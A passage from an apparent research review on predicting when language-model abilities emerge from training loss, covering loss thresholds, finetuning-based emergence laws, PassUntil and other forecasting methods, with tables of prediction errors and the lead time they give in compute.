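Gadre and colleagues trained models on between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter, where about 20 makes the best use of compute. Average error still followed loss on C4 among models trained on the same text. They used a formula to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The prediction was accurate to within one percentage point and was based on runs that together used a twentieth of the compute. They also applied the formula to a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 640 tokens per parameter.

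Those predictions covered only 17 of the 46 tests, chosen because a model with 154 million parameters had already scored at least 10 points above chance on each. This selection leaves out the tests on which a model that size had yet to reach any threshold. The only evidence at a threshold comes from Du and colleagues' long runs, which included more extreme overtraining. Their smallest model was trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter and their largest on about 80, yet MMLU scores rose at about the same loss in both. So far there is no sign that overtraining changes the loss at which a threshold occurs, but the evidence comes from the same three runs that were used to identify the threshold.

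### When the loss can hardly fall any further

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced models with the same loss but different abilities. They used artificial text, generated by simple grammars and by one of Meta's OPT models, so that they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. Their models learned to fill in a missing token instead of predicting the next one.

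Once the loss was close to its minimum, models still did better on later tasks if they were larger or if training continued after the loss had stopped falling. They did worse if training included an extra goal meant to spoil later performance without raising the loss. Among models with the same loss, those with a flatter minimum, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less, tended to do better.

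Du and colleagues reply that large language models are far from the minimum loss. The scaling formula supports this, putting Chinchilla 0.15 nats above the minimum and Du and colleagues' most heavily overtrained model 0.37 nats above it. They add that Liu and colleagues tested models after further training on the task, while the loss-threshold results come from prompting.

The second reply is stronger than it may look, because a model at the minimum loss gives the true probability of every token in text like its training data. Two such models would therefore give identical answers to prompts drawn from that kind of text. Liu and colleagues found differences because they trained a new output layer on the models' internal representations, which can differ even when the predictions don't. In some tests, they also adjusted the rest of the model.

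Finetuned models of ordinary text don't seem to show the problem at practical losses. When Snell and colleagues finetuned OpenLLaMA checkpoints with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, all three sizes followed the same curve. Liu and colleagues' result is a counterexample to the general claim, but it casts little doubt on thresholds around 2 nats.

### More parameters without more computation

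Mixture-of-experts models are a much bigger problem. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Adding experts gives the model more parameters to store information in but keeps the computation per token about the same. Many leading models now use this design, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of which were active for each token. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the error rate followed training loss regardless of how many experts were inactive.

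Mixture-of-experts models with equal training loss did not have equal ability on GSM8K and a variant called GSM-Plus. Adding experts kept lowering the training loss, but beyond a certain point the models became worse at predicting the correct solutions, and GSM8K accuracy sometimes fell. At the same training loss, models that used more experts per token solved more problems. Performance on the mathematics tests peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for models trained on 125 billion tokens.

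A better explanation than overfitting is that extra experts help a model store facts, and knowing more facts lowers its average loss. Working through a word problem depends more on how much computation the model does per token, which extra inactive experts don't increase. In the queue of skills described in the previous section, these models learn facts earlier relative to multi-step arithmetic, so the same loss corresponds to a different set of skills. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text, is not enough to explain the result, because the loss on held-out text fell too.

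Nakamura and colleagues tried to close the gap afterwards with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and with more computation at test time. Neither changed the pattern. They also found the learning rate and initial parameters could produce similar gaps between loss and reasoning. This appears to conflict with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that a tenfold change in learning rate made no difference. The choice of tests could explain the disagreement, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't include worked mathematics problems.

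*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports a milder version of the same effect. On most tasks, loss predicted error closely at every level of sparsity (the share of the model that is inactive for each token). But on some tasks, sparser models did worse than denser ones with similar loss. The suggested reason is again that sparser models do less computation when they answer.

According to Nakamura and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 also found that models with the same training loss could differ markedly in reasoning. Du and Zeng did their work on loss thresholds at Zhipu AI, the company that makes the GLM models.

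None of these studies measured the loss at which scores first rise above chance. But if two models with equal loss solve very different numbers of GSM8K problems, they probably began to solve them at different losses. There is less reason to expect the threshold to differ between models on tests of factual knowledge.

### The same layers, used twice

Looped Transformers instead add computation without adding parameters. They run the input through the same group of layers several times, so a shallow model does as much computation as a deeper one.

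*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped models with an ordinary 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters, all trained on 250 billion tokens of The Pile. A 12-layer model looped twice had a higher perplexity, and so a higher loss, than the 24-layer model, as expected with about half as many parameters in its layers. But it scored 34.3% on math word problems, against 29.3% for the 24-layer model.

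The looped models were relatively weak at recalling facts, and their advantage was larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. A set of artificial arithmetic problems, which need many successive steps of calculation but few parameters, shows why. A model with one layer got 24.5% of them right. When that layer ran eight times in a row, accuracy rose to 73.2%, the same as for a model with eight separate layers.

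*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, including looped versions of Mamba-2. The deeper models without loops had the best perplexity, but the looped models were competitive on average in tests and sometimes did better.

In both looped and mixture-of-experts models, changing the number of parameters without changing the computation affects the loss more than it affects reasoning. This may be why Llama and Mamba looked so alike in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, since those models had nearly the same number of parameters and used all of them for every token. The researchers' view that other architectures were unlikely to behave very differently now looks wrong for mathematics.

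### Chemical language models

The link between loss and ability can be even weaker outside ordinary text. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols, then used them to predict properties such as activity against HIV. Larger models, more data and longer training all lowered the loss.

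Lower loss did not reliably improve the predictions. In one experiment, the team saved 17 checkpoints of a 4.87-million-parameter model during four passes through 42.4 billion tokens. They trained a simple classifier or regression on each checkpoint's internal representations. On 26 of 36 tasks, results tended to get worse as the loss fell. Finetuning the whole model gave more stable results, but they stopped improving early. In the longer-training experiment, performance peaked before the end of the first pass through the data.

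These models fill in missing symbols and need extra training for each task, so they are closer to Liu and colleagues' models than to a prompted language model. But when Sagawa and Kojima tried the same kind of flatness measure, it also failed to predict performance reliably. Predicting the next or missing symbol in a molecule's notation may have less to do with the molecule's medical or physical properties than predicting text has to do with answering questions about that text.

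### The claim that survives

In their October 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues call their working assumption the *perplexity-capability correspondence*. They rely on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results to extend it to models that differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer. The assumption is too broad in including models with different architectures.

The evidence supports a narrower claim. Models have about the same average score on a prompted test at the same loss, apart from variation between seeds, if they share:

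- a mixture of training text and a tokenizer
- an architecture with a similar balance between parameters and computation per token
- the validation text used to measure loss
- the questions, answer options and prompt format of the test

Model size and the amount of training can then vary widely. The claim is best supported for tests of knowledge and common sense on which models already beat chance. The evidence that it holds for the loss at which scores first rise comes from a few runs by Du and colleagues and from the OpenLLaMA models. Snell and colleagues note that nobody had properly tested the claim for models trained by *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one.

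A loss threshold may no longer hold when the training recipe changes, so a developer who makes a mixture-of-experts model sparser, adds more code to the training text or filters out hazardous material should measure it again. Thresholds are therefore most useful within a single series of models trained with the same recipe. They are much less useful to outsiders comparing models from different companies, because outsiders usually know neither the training text nor the loss.

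## Can a threshold be estimated while every model still scores at chance?

If every model scores at chance on a test, a forecaster can infer from the scores only that the threshold lies below the lowest loss reached so far. Estimating the threshold requires another measurement that changes before the scores do. The best-tested method is to finetune weak models on the task, which on four tests put the threshold within 0.1 nats of its actual value. But small changes to the data used for the fit sometimes ruined the prediction, and there seems to be no published replication.

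### What a flat curve reveals

In the bent line that Snell and colleagues fitted to OpenLLaMA's scores, a model whose loss *L* is above the threshold *E* gets the constant score *B*, and the slope *A* applies only below *E*. If every model's loss is above *E*, the scores contain no information about *A* or about how far below those losses *E* lies. Suppose a developer's models have losses between 2.6 and 1.9 nats and all score 25% on MMLU. Thresholds of 1.89 and 1.7 would both fit these scores perfectly. So would a threshold below the irreducible loss, in which case no model trained on this kind of text would ever beat chance. Statisticians would call *E* *unidentified* here, and adding more checkpoints in the same range of losses wouldn't change that.

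Chance-level scores can still set a precise upper limit on the threshold. In Du and colleagues' models, MMLU accuracy rose by nearly 0.8 points for every 0.01 nats that loss fell below the threshold, and MMLU has enough questions to distinguish a rise of that size from guessing. A crossing therefore shows up in the scores almost as soon as it happens, though they give no sign of it beforehand.

A forecaster can still estimate the threshold by adding an assumption. If they start by assuming that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.7 and 2.3, and scores stay at chance down to a loss of 1.9, they would conclude that it is between 1.7 and 1.9. But the lower limit of 1.7 comes entirely from the assumption.

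### Accurate forecasts that start above chance

Many published forecasts of test scores are accurate because they begin after this problem has gone away. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from training compute *C*:

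$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *Q* is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives 0, and *A* and *α* are fitted separately for each test. The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were noisy enough to disturb the fit.

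Krajewski and colleagues also compared this direct formula with a two-stage method, which first predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from that loss. The average relative error was about 2% for the direct formula and between 6% and 7% for the two-stage method, depending on whether a straight line or an S-curve linked loss to accuracy. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted accuracy. The 2% figure may be too low, since the errors listed for individual tests average 4.7%.

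A forecast based on a loss threshold also has two stages, so this result is a reason for caution about such forecasts. It is only weak evidence against loss as a measure of ability, because all the models compared were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At a fixed ratio, compute determines loss, so predicting loss first adds a step without adding information. Loss is more useful when the ratio varies.

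A second set of models, trained only on C4, stayed near chance on code and mathematics. The team fitted curves to the eight tests on which accuracy had risen more than 10 points above chance and could not fit curves to the rest. They acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which differs from test to test.

### Bringing the threshold within reach

Snell and colleagues finetuned OpenLLaMA checkpoints on questions like those in a test. Scores then began to rise at a higher loss than with prompting alone, so checkpoints that had scored at chance now did better. Using more finetuning questions raised this threshold further.

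This gives the forecaster a series of thresholds to measure, one for each amount of finetuning data. The threshold for a prompted model should be where the series ends up as the amount of data shrinks to almost nothing. Snell and colleagues describe the series with a formula they call the *emergence law*:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

*D* is the number of finetuning examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted constants. For predictions, *D* equals the number of worked examples in the prompt, which was five for MMLU and six for GSM8K.

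The data come from checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, the smallest in the series. The researchers used six checkpoints for MMLU, saved after between 42 billion and 1 trillion tokens, and eight or nine for the other tests. They finetuned each checkpoint on the full set of questions and on random subsets as small as a few hundred questions, drawing two subsets of each size. MMLU has no training set, so they finetuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on its separate validation questions.

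They did not measure each threshold separately. Instead, they put the emergence law into the bent line and fitted everything at once:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max\big(E(D) - L,\, 0\big) + B$$

The slope *A* is the same for every amount of finetuning. The fit gives more weight to runs with less finetuning data, because they are closest to the prompted case. An optional term allows for the easy gains that finetuning brings even to a model that can't do the task. On GSM8K, for example, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training set gets 2.6% right.

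Measurements with the smallest amounts of finetuning data matter because the emergence law must be extrapolated a long way, down to the few examples in a prompt. Suppose that scores start to rise at a loss of 2.08 nats after finetuning on 200 examples and at 2.38 nats after 2,000. With natural logarithms, laws with *α* = 2 and *α* = 3 both fit these points exactly, but for a prompt with five examples the first predicts a threshold of 1.82 nats and the second 1.93. Only measurements with other amounts of finetuning data, preferably fewer than 200 examples, could show which is right.

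The threshold seems to move only when the model's parameters change. On MMLU, it was about the same with five worked examples in the prompt as with none. Training an artificial prefix to put before the question, while keeping the model's own parameters fixed, didn't move it either. A very restricted form of finetuning, which makes only the simplest kind of change to each block of parameters, worked about as well as full finetuning. Snell and colleagues don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change that pretraining would have made later or brings out an ability the model already has.

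### How close were the predictions?

To check the predictions, the team used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, which rose above chance by the end of training on all four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They fitted the bent line to the prompted scores of all three model sizes and took its bend as the true threshold.

| Test | Predicted threshold, nats | Measured threshold, nats | Error, nats | 90% interval for the prediction |
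|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813 to 2.003 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825 to 1.869 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781 to 1.843 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712 to 1.804 |

All four errors are within 0.1 nats, the standard of success that Snell and colleagues had set. Three predictions put the ability slightly too early. The fourth, for CoLA, had the largest error and put it too late, which is worse for anyone relying on the forecast as a warning.

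The standard was fairly easy to meet on three of the tests. The 3-billion-parameter model's final loss must lie between 1.833 and 1.984, because it had passed the GSM8K threshold but not the one for CoLA. The other three thresholds were therefore at most 0.17 nats below that loss. A guess of 0.085 nats below the final loss would have met the standard on all three without finetuning, although nobody could have known in advance to pick that number. The emergence law did better than the standard required, which is more impressive than just meeting it.

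The intervals look too narrow, because the measured thresholds for MMLU and CoLA both fall outside them. If four 90% intervals were accurate and independent, two or more would exclude the measured threshold only about 5% of the time. The team computed the intervals by drawing 100,000 sets of parameters at random, favouring those that fitted the data well, and recording the threshold each set implied. The width of the intervals also depends on a setting that the team had to tune before the sampling would work. Refitting the law to resampled data gave intervals that excluded the same two thresholds.

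Neither kind of interval accounts for random variation between pretraining runs. All the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints come from a single run, and Baherwani and colleagues found that a model's random initialization affects when it acquires an ability. Even a perfect estimate from one run could therefore be wrong for another.

A bigger concern is how easily the fit breaks down. Snell and colleagues repeated it with parts of the data removed:

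- Without the three smallest amounts of finetuning data, the error grew to 0.99 nats on CommonsenseQA and 1.51 on CoLA.
- Without the two largest amounts, it grew to 1.02 nats on MMLU.
- With only one of the two random draws of questions, the error on CommonsenseQA was 0.04 nats for one draw and 1.56 for the other.

A real forecaster would have no measured threshold to check the estimate against. An error of 1.56 nats would still look implausible, because it would put the threshold either far above losses at which models were still guessing or far below the irreducible loss. An error of 0.24 nats, which one of the draws gave on MMLU, could be much harder to spot. The team also tested these choices on the same four tests they used to report the method's accuracy, so the method may do worse on new tests.

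For GSM8K, however, three of the eight checkpoints used for the fit were already past the threshold. Snell and colleagues note in a footnote that these checkpoints solved fewer than 3% of the problems, so nobody without access to the larger models would have noticed. Leaving out those three gave an error of 0.110 nats, just outside the standard, and leaving out one more gave 0.044. The result therefore doesn't depend on having seen the ability appear, but the difference between the two errors shows how much chance is involved.

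The method also fails when a task is so hard that no amount of finetuning lifts any existing model above chance, because the finetuned scores are then flat too and give the forecaster no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues suspect this could happen with tasks that combine many different skills, such as those given to AI agents.

### A forecast for a model that doesn't exist

The team also tried the method on APPS, a set of programming problems too difficult for the largest model available. With one attempt at each problem, Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04%, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%.

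Finetuning on APPS moved the threshold here too. The emergence law predicted that prompted models would start to improve at a loss of 1.36 nats, roughly 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss. To convert the predicted loss into a model size, the team fitted a scaling law to the final losses of four LLaMA 2 models, all trained on 2 trillion tokens. The most likely size was about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. The resampling method gave a wider range of 225 billion to 830 billion.

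Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because that would take a much larger model trained on the same text, and Meta's later models used different text. The forecast also rests on less data than the earlier forecasts. It uses three models, the fewest that can determine a bent line. It also uses a scaling law whose three constants were fitted to four losses that the team read off a published graph. The forecast's ranges include uncertainty in the threshold but not in that scaling law.

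Guessing almost never produces a working program, so even the 70-billion-parameter model's 0.16% success rate could be an early sign of the ability.

### Counting very rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that uses such rare successes. A model answers the same question repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Its estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. PassUntil can therefore detect a success rate of one in 50,000 in a model that would score zero on an ordinary test.

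The estimates are too high on average, because the procedure stops right after a success. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of nearly 7 in 1,000. This bias matters less when comparing a forecast with a result if both use the same procedure.

If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of model size *N*, and a perfect model would have no loss on the answer, then

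$$\text{success rate} = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where *c* and *α* are fitted constants. This curve has no threshold, and very low rates are enough to determine it. For example, if a tenfold increase in size raises the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the formula predicts 1.6% after another tenfold increase and 8% after one more.

The team trained two series of models, one on code and one on code mixed with general text. They fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. The tests were HumanEval, in which models write short Python functions, and two BIG-Bench tasks, one about dates and one about naming films from rows of emoji. The team fitted either one curve to the whole test or a separate curve to each question.

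| Test | Training text | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.28% | +21.3% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and general text | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19.3% |

The errors are relative, so +9.3% on the first row means the prediction was 6.55% and the actual value was 5.99%. Hu and colleagues highlight the error of 0.05%, but it is the smallest of the eight in the table. On Emoji Movie, the test that other researchers had cited as an example of an emergent ability, the more detailed method had an error of 19%.

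These results show that abilities can improve steadily while models score zero on an ordinary test, but not that the method can predict when an ability becomes useful. The target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used in the fit, and it still succeeded less than once in 250 attempts on the two BIG-Bench tasks.

The formula also failed on a harder set of eight tasks, in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples in the prompt. On three of them, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so even this method could not measure their success rates. On the other five, success rates grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smaller models would have predicted the ability later than it appeared.

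Hu and colleagues show mathematically that a chain of reasoning steps would have the opposite effect, because the hardest step eventually slows progress. They suggest instead that a model may have two ways of solving a problem. One works slightly better in small models, while the other improves faster with size and eventually overtakes it. A curve with two such components fitted the data more closely, but this is weak support because the curve has more adjustable constants and the team fitted it after seeing all the results. If the explanation is right, results from small models may not reveal the component that matters in larger ones.

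PassUntil works only on tests where guessing scores zero, so MMLU needs a different approach. With four options per question, a model at chance answers correctly about one time in four, and repeating the question doesn't separate knowledge from luck.

### When easy and hard questions cancel out

An average score can stay flat while scores on easier and harder questions move in opposite directions. If accuracy on the easier half of a test fell from 35% to 31% while accuracy on the harder half rose from 15% to 19%, the overall score would stay at 25%. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that such cancellation explains why some multiple-choice scores stay flat before they rise.

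One study tested 56 language models on MMLU and sorted the questions by how well models below the threshold had done on them. It measured performance with a continuous score based on the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. As compute increased, the score on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again and kept rising. On the hardest questions, it fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out until the score on the easy questions began its second rise, at about the same compute as the jump in overall accuracy. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

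Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain distractions that mislead medium-sized models. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct answer the lowest probability, and one of the two answers they rated most likely would have been correct without the word "doesn't".

Part of the pattern could come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. Suppose models first develop a preference for the letter A and later lose it. Questions whose answer is A would look easy, and scores on them would rise and then fall, while scores on the other questions would fall and then rise. The average would hardly move. The two MMLU questions they print as examples would fit this. On the easy one, the average probabilities for A, B, C and D were 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, and on the hard one the correct answer was D. Two questions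 are too few to establish this, but it would be simple to check whether easy and hard questions tend to have different correct letters.

The Slice-and-Sandwich forecasting method uses only models below the threshold. It fits one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, extends both to higher compute, and averages them. It then converts the average to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same models. On an arithmetic task, a set of Persian-language questions, and MMLU, its forecasts matched the later rise in accuracy more closely than an S-curve fitted to overall accuracy did. The S-curve is a weak baseline, though, because nearly flat scores provide little information about its shape.

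The method uses models that are all at chance, which most other methods can't do. But Wu and Lo chose the threshold by hand, after looking at the accuracy of all 56 models, and then used every model below it. In each test, the models they used therefore extended just to the point where scores on easy questions were starting their second rise. A forecaster whose best model was well short of the threshold would not see that rise. They also chose the shapes of the two curves after seeing how scores on easy and hard questions changed. Their thresholds are in compute, and the models come from many developers, so the results provide little evidence about a threshold in loss.

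### Forecasts from token probabilities

Two methods from 2026 use the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens, which contain more information than the average loss. Both predict scores better than the average loss does, but neither study tested its method on an ability that had not yet appeared.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a good next step when it sees the steps before it. The paper calculates 80 of these measures, including how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely ones, and picks the one that extrapolates best in the early part of a training run.

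They tried this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. Using the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on validation loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on compute. On MMLU, the error was 0.1 points.

To make these predictions, the team had to know how accuracy had changed with the proxy during the first 80,000 steps. If accuracy had been flat at chance, they would have had no relationship to extend. On harder reasoning tests, including competition mathematics, they extrapolated only the proxy during pretraining, not accuracy. The proxy followed a smooth curve to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of its range. But forecasting accuracy would also require knowing the proxy value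 at which a model starts to get answers right, which is another unidentified threshold.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast task accuracy, using data from 144 public training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network predicts later accuracy scores from those in the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens of validation text. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to the average loss, even though the team gave the S-curves the true future loss.

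Most of the improvement came from the history of scores, since a version of the network without any loss information achieved about 90% of the gain. Adding the average loss to that version brought no benefit, and only the token-by-token probabilities helped further. The team reports no separate results for tasks on which a model was still at chance at the 20% mark. A low average error wouldn't show that the network can predict when scores will leave chance, because predicting "no change" is usually right for such a task until its scores suddenly rise. The network may have learned from other runs that a flat MMLU curve tends to rise later, but it could learn that only from models that had already crossed the threshold.

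### A warning sign inside the model

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did make predictions before an ability appeared, and tested them with rules fixed in advance. The models were tiny two-layer ones trained on artificial languages, and the ability was copying a sequence from earlier in the input. As in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, copying depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe used the formation of that head as the sign that copying would follow.

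In 30 runs that differed only in their seed, the models took between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps to learn to copy. The head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and models in which it formed sooner almost always learned to copy sooner. A training loss threshold, chosen in hindsight to work as well as possible, ranked the runs equally well. But the models typically crossed it only 50 steps before they could copy, because learning to copy was itself lowering the loss.

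Howe then held the rule fixed and applied it to 20 new runs, half with a wider model and sparser repetition in the text and half with a different artificial language. In 19 of them, copying appeared within the predicted 300-step window. In a separate experiment, halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay of about 975 steps between the warning sign and copying. The ratio between the two steps stayed nearly constant, with copying appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign did. If the head formed at step 5,000, for example, the ratio would predict copying at around step 5,950. This version of the rule was right in all five runs of another test with fixed rules.

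The warning sign can also be misleading. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without copying, and trained ten models that had no way of learning to copy. The previous-token head still formed in all ten. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed these false alarms.

Howe's rule gets around flat scores by using evidence from models that had already learned to copy. Researchers discovered what the previous-token head does by studying such models, and Howe set the length of the delay from runs in which copying had appeared. The same approach could work for a larger model if small ones acquire the ability in the same way. It can't be used for an ability that no model has yet shown unless researchers can work out in advance which internal parts the ability will need.

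## How much warning does a loss threshold give?

In the most direct test on language models, forecasts of a loss threshold first became accurate when reaching the ability still required two to four times as much compute as had been used so far. That could give weeks of warning within one training run, or five to eleven months between model generations at the current rate of compute growth. But an error that looks small in nats can remove much of this warning.

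### Withholding the strongest checkpoints

The forecasts in the previous section used every checkpoint that Snell and colleagues had chosen from the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. To find out how early the method would have worked, they refitted the emergence law without the last checkpoint, then without the last two, three and four. Each refit shows what a forecaster would have concluded at an earlier stage of training.

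The table gives each fit's error in nats. As before, a fit succeeds if its error is at most 0.1. The lead is the compute of the earliest checkpoint past the threshold, divided by the compute of the strongest checkpoint in the earliest successful fit.

| Checkpoints withheld | MMLU | GSM8K | CoLA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| Last one | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.985 |
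| Last two | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| Last three | 0.664 | 0.110 | 2.217 | 0.616 |
| Last four | 2.308 | 0.044 | 1.039 | 0.581 |
| **Lead in compute** | **4.3×** | **3.9×** | **2.3×** | **1.9×** |

On CommonsenseQA, the only successful fit used all the checkpoints. Its lead of 1.9 is just the distance from the end of the small model's training to the first larger checkpoint past the threshold. Removing one checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 nats to nearly 1 nat.

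The GSM8K lead is the most doubtful, because a failed forecast lies between the successes. Snell and colleagues attribute this near miss to noise. But if a success counted only when every later fit also succeeded, GSM8K would have no lead, because the fits with two or fewer checkpoints withheld all include at least one of the three checkpoints already past the threshold. The lead also drops from 3.9 to 3.0 if it is measured to the small model's own first checkpoint past the threshold.

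All four figures are coarse, because the later checkpoints are about 210 billion tokens apart. On MMLU, for example, the forecast worked with checkpoints up to 629 billion tokens and failed with those up to 419 billion, so the longest lead at which it works could be anywhere between 4.3-fold and 6.5-fold.

### OpenAI's thousandfold forecast

Snell and colleagues say their leads are far shorter than the lead of a forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, the test of writing short Python functions. It registered the predictions before training finished and used only information available before the run.

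The fitted formula was a power law in compute *C*:

$$-\,\text{average}\,\log(\text{success rate}) = a\,C^{-k}$$

where *a* and *k* are positive constants. Very low success rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one that OpenAI plotted, and almost as good for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

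The restriction to solved problems explains most of the difference in how far ahead the forecasts reached. Like Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts, OpenAI's started from above-chance performance, so the company could already measure the slope of the curve it was extrapolating.

OpenAI's other forecast is more relevant to loss thresholds. The company used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate. A loss forecast that accurate could give years of warning if a developer knew the exact threshold for an ability, but the threshold is less certain than the forecast.

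### What a tenth of a nat costs

To convert an error in loss into an error in compute, start from the scaling law with separate terms for model size *N* and data *D*. When a developer splits compute between the two in the best way, *N* grows as *C* to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*), and *D* as *C* to the power *α*/(*α* + *β*). Both terms then shrink at the same rate, which gives

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

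*E* is again the irreducible loss, and *k* is a new constant. The compute exponent *γ* is about 0.18 with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

Now let *r* be the reducible loss at the forecast threshold, meaning the part above *E*. If the real threshold is lower by *δ* nats, the compute needed to reach it is larger than forecast by the factor

$$\frac{C_{\text{real}}}{C_{\text{forecast}}} = \left(\frac{r}{r-\delta}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

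Suppose that the forecast threshold is 0.3 nats above the loss floor (*r* = 0.3) and the scaling exponent *γ* is 0.15. If the true threshold is 0.1 nats lower than forecast, reaching it takes about 15 times the forecast compute (1.5 to the power 6.7). If it is 0.1 nats higher, reaching it takes only about a seventh. The factors differ because equal reductions in loss require a larger multiple of compute as the loss nears the floor.

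With these constants, a forecast can be off by more than its lead and still count as successful. A model with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold would have a reducible loss of 0.37 nats instead of 0.3, so a fourfold lead in compute is only 0.07 nats. If a forecaster expected the ability after four times as much compute but set the threshold 0.1 nats too high, the ability would take 60 times as much. With the threshold set 0.1 nats too low, the ability would already have appeared before the forecast.

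The constants vary by model family, however, and in some families the same drop in loss takes less compute. The first OpenLLaMA checkpoint to pass the GSM8K threshold came from the small model at 629 billion tokens, and the first to pass the MMLU threshold took 4.3 times as much compute. The two thresholds are 0.17 nats apart, so lowering the loss by 0.1 nats in this family takes roughly two to three times as much compute. The factor for LLaMA 2 is similar, at 2.5. Snell and colleagues read its final losses off a published graph as 1.75 nats for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the 70-billion one, which used ten times the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives larger factors, from five to more than eleven for each 0.1 nats, at losses between 2.2 and 2.0.

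The next table converts the error of the earliest successful fit on each test into compute. The last column uses the constants from the example and assumes the threshold was lower than forecast.

| Test | Lead | Error, nats | Error in compute, at 2.5× per 0.1 nats | Error in compute, constants from the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 0.076 | 2.0× | 7.0× |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 0.044 | 1.5× | 2.9× |
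| CoLA | 2.3× | 0.026 | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 0.003 | 1.0× | 1.1× |

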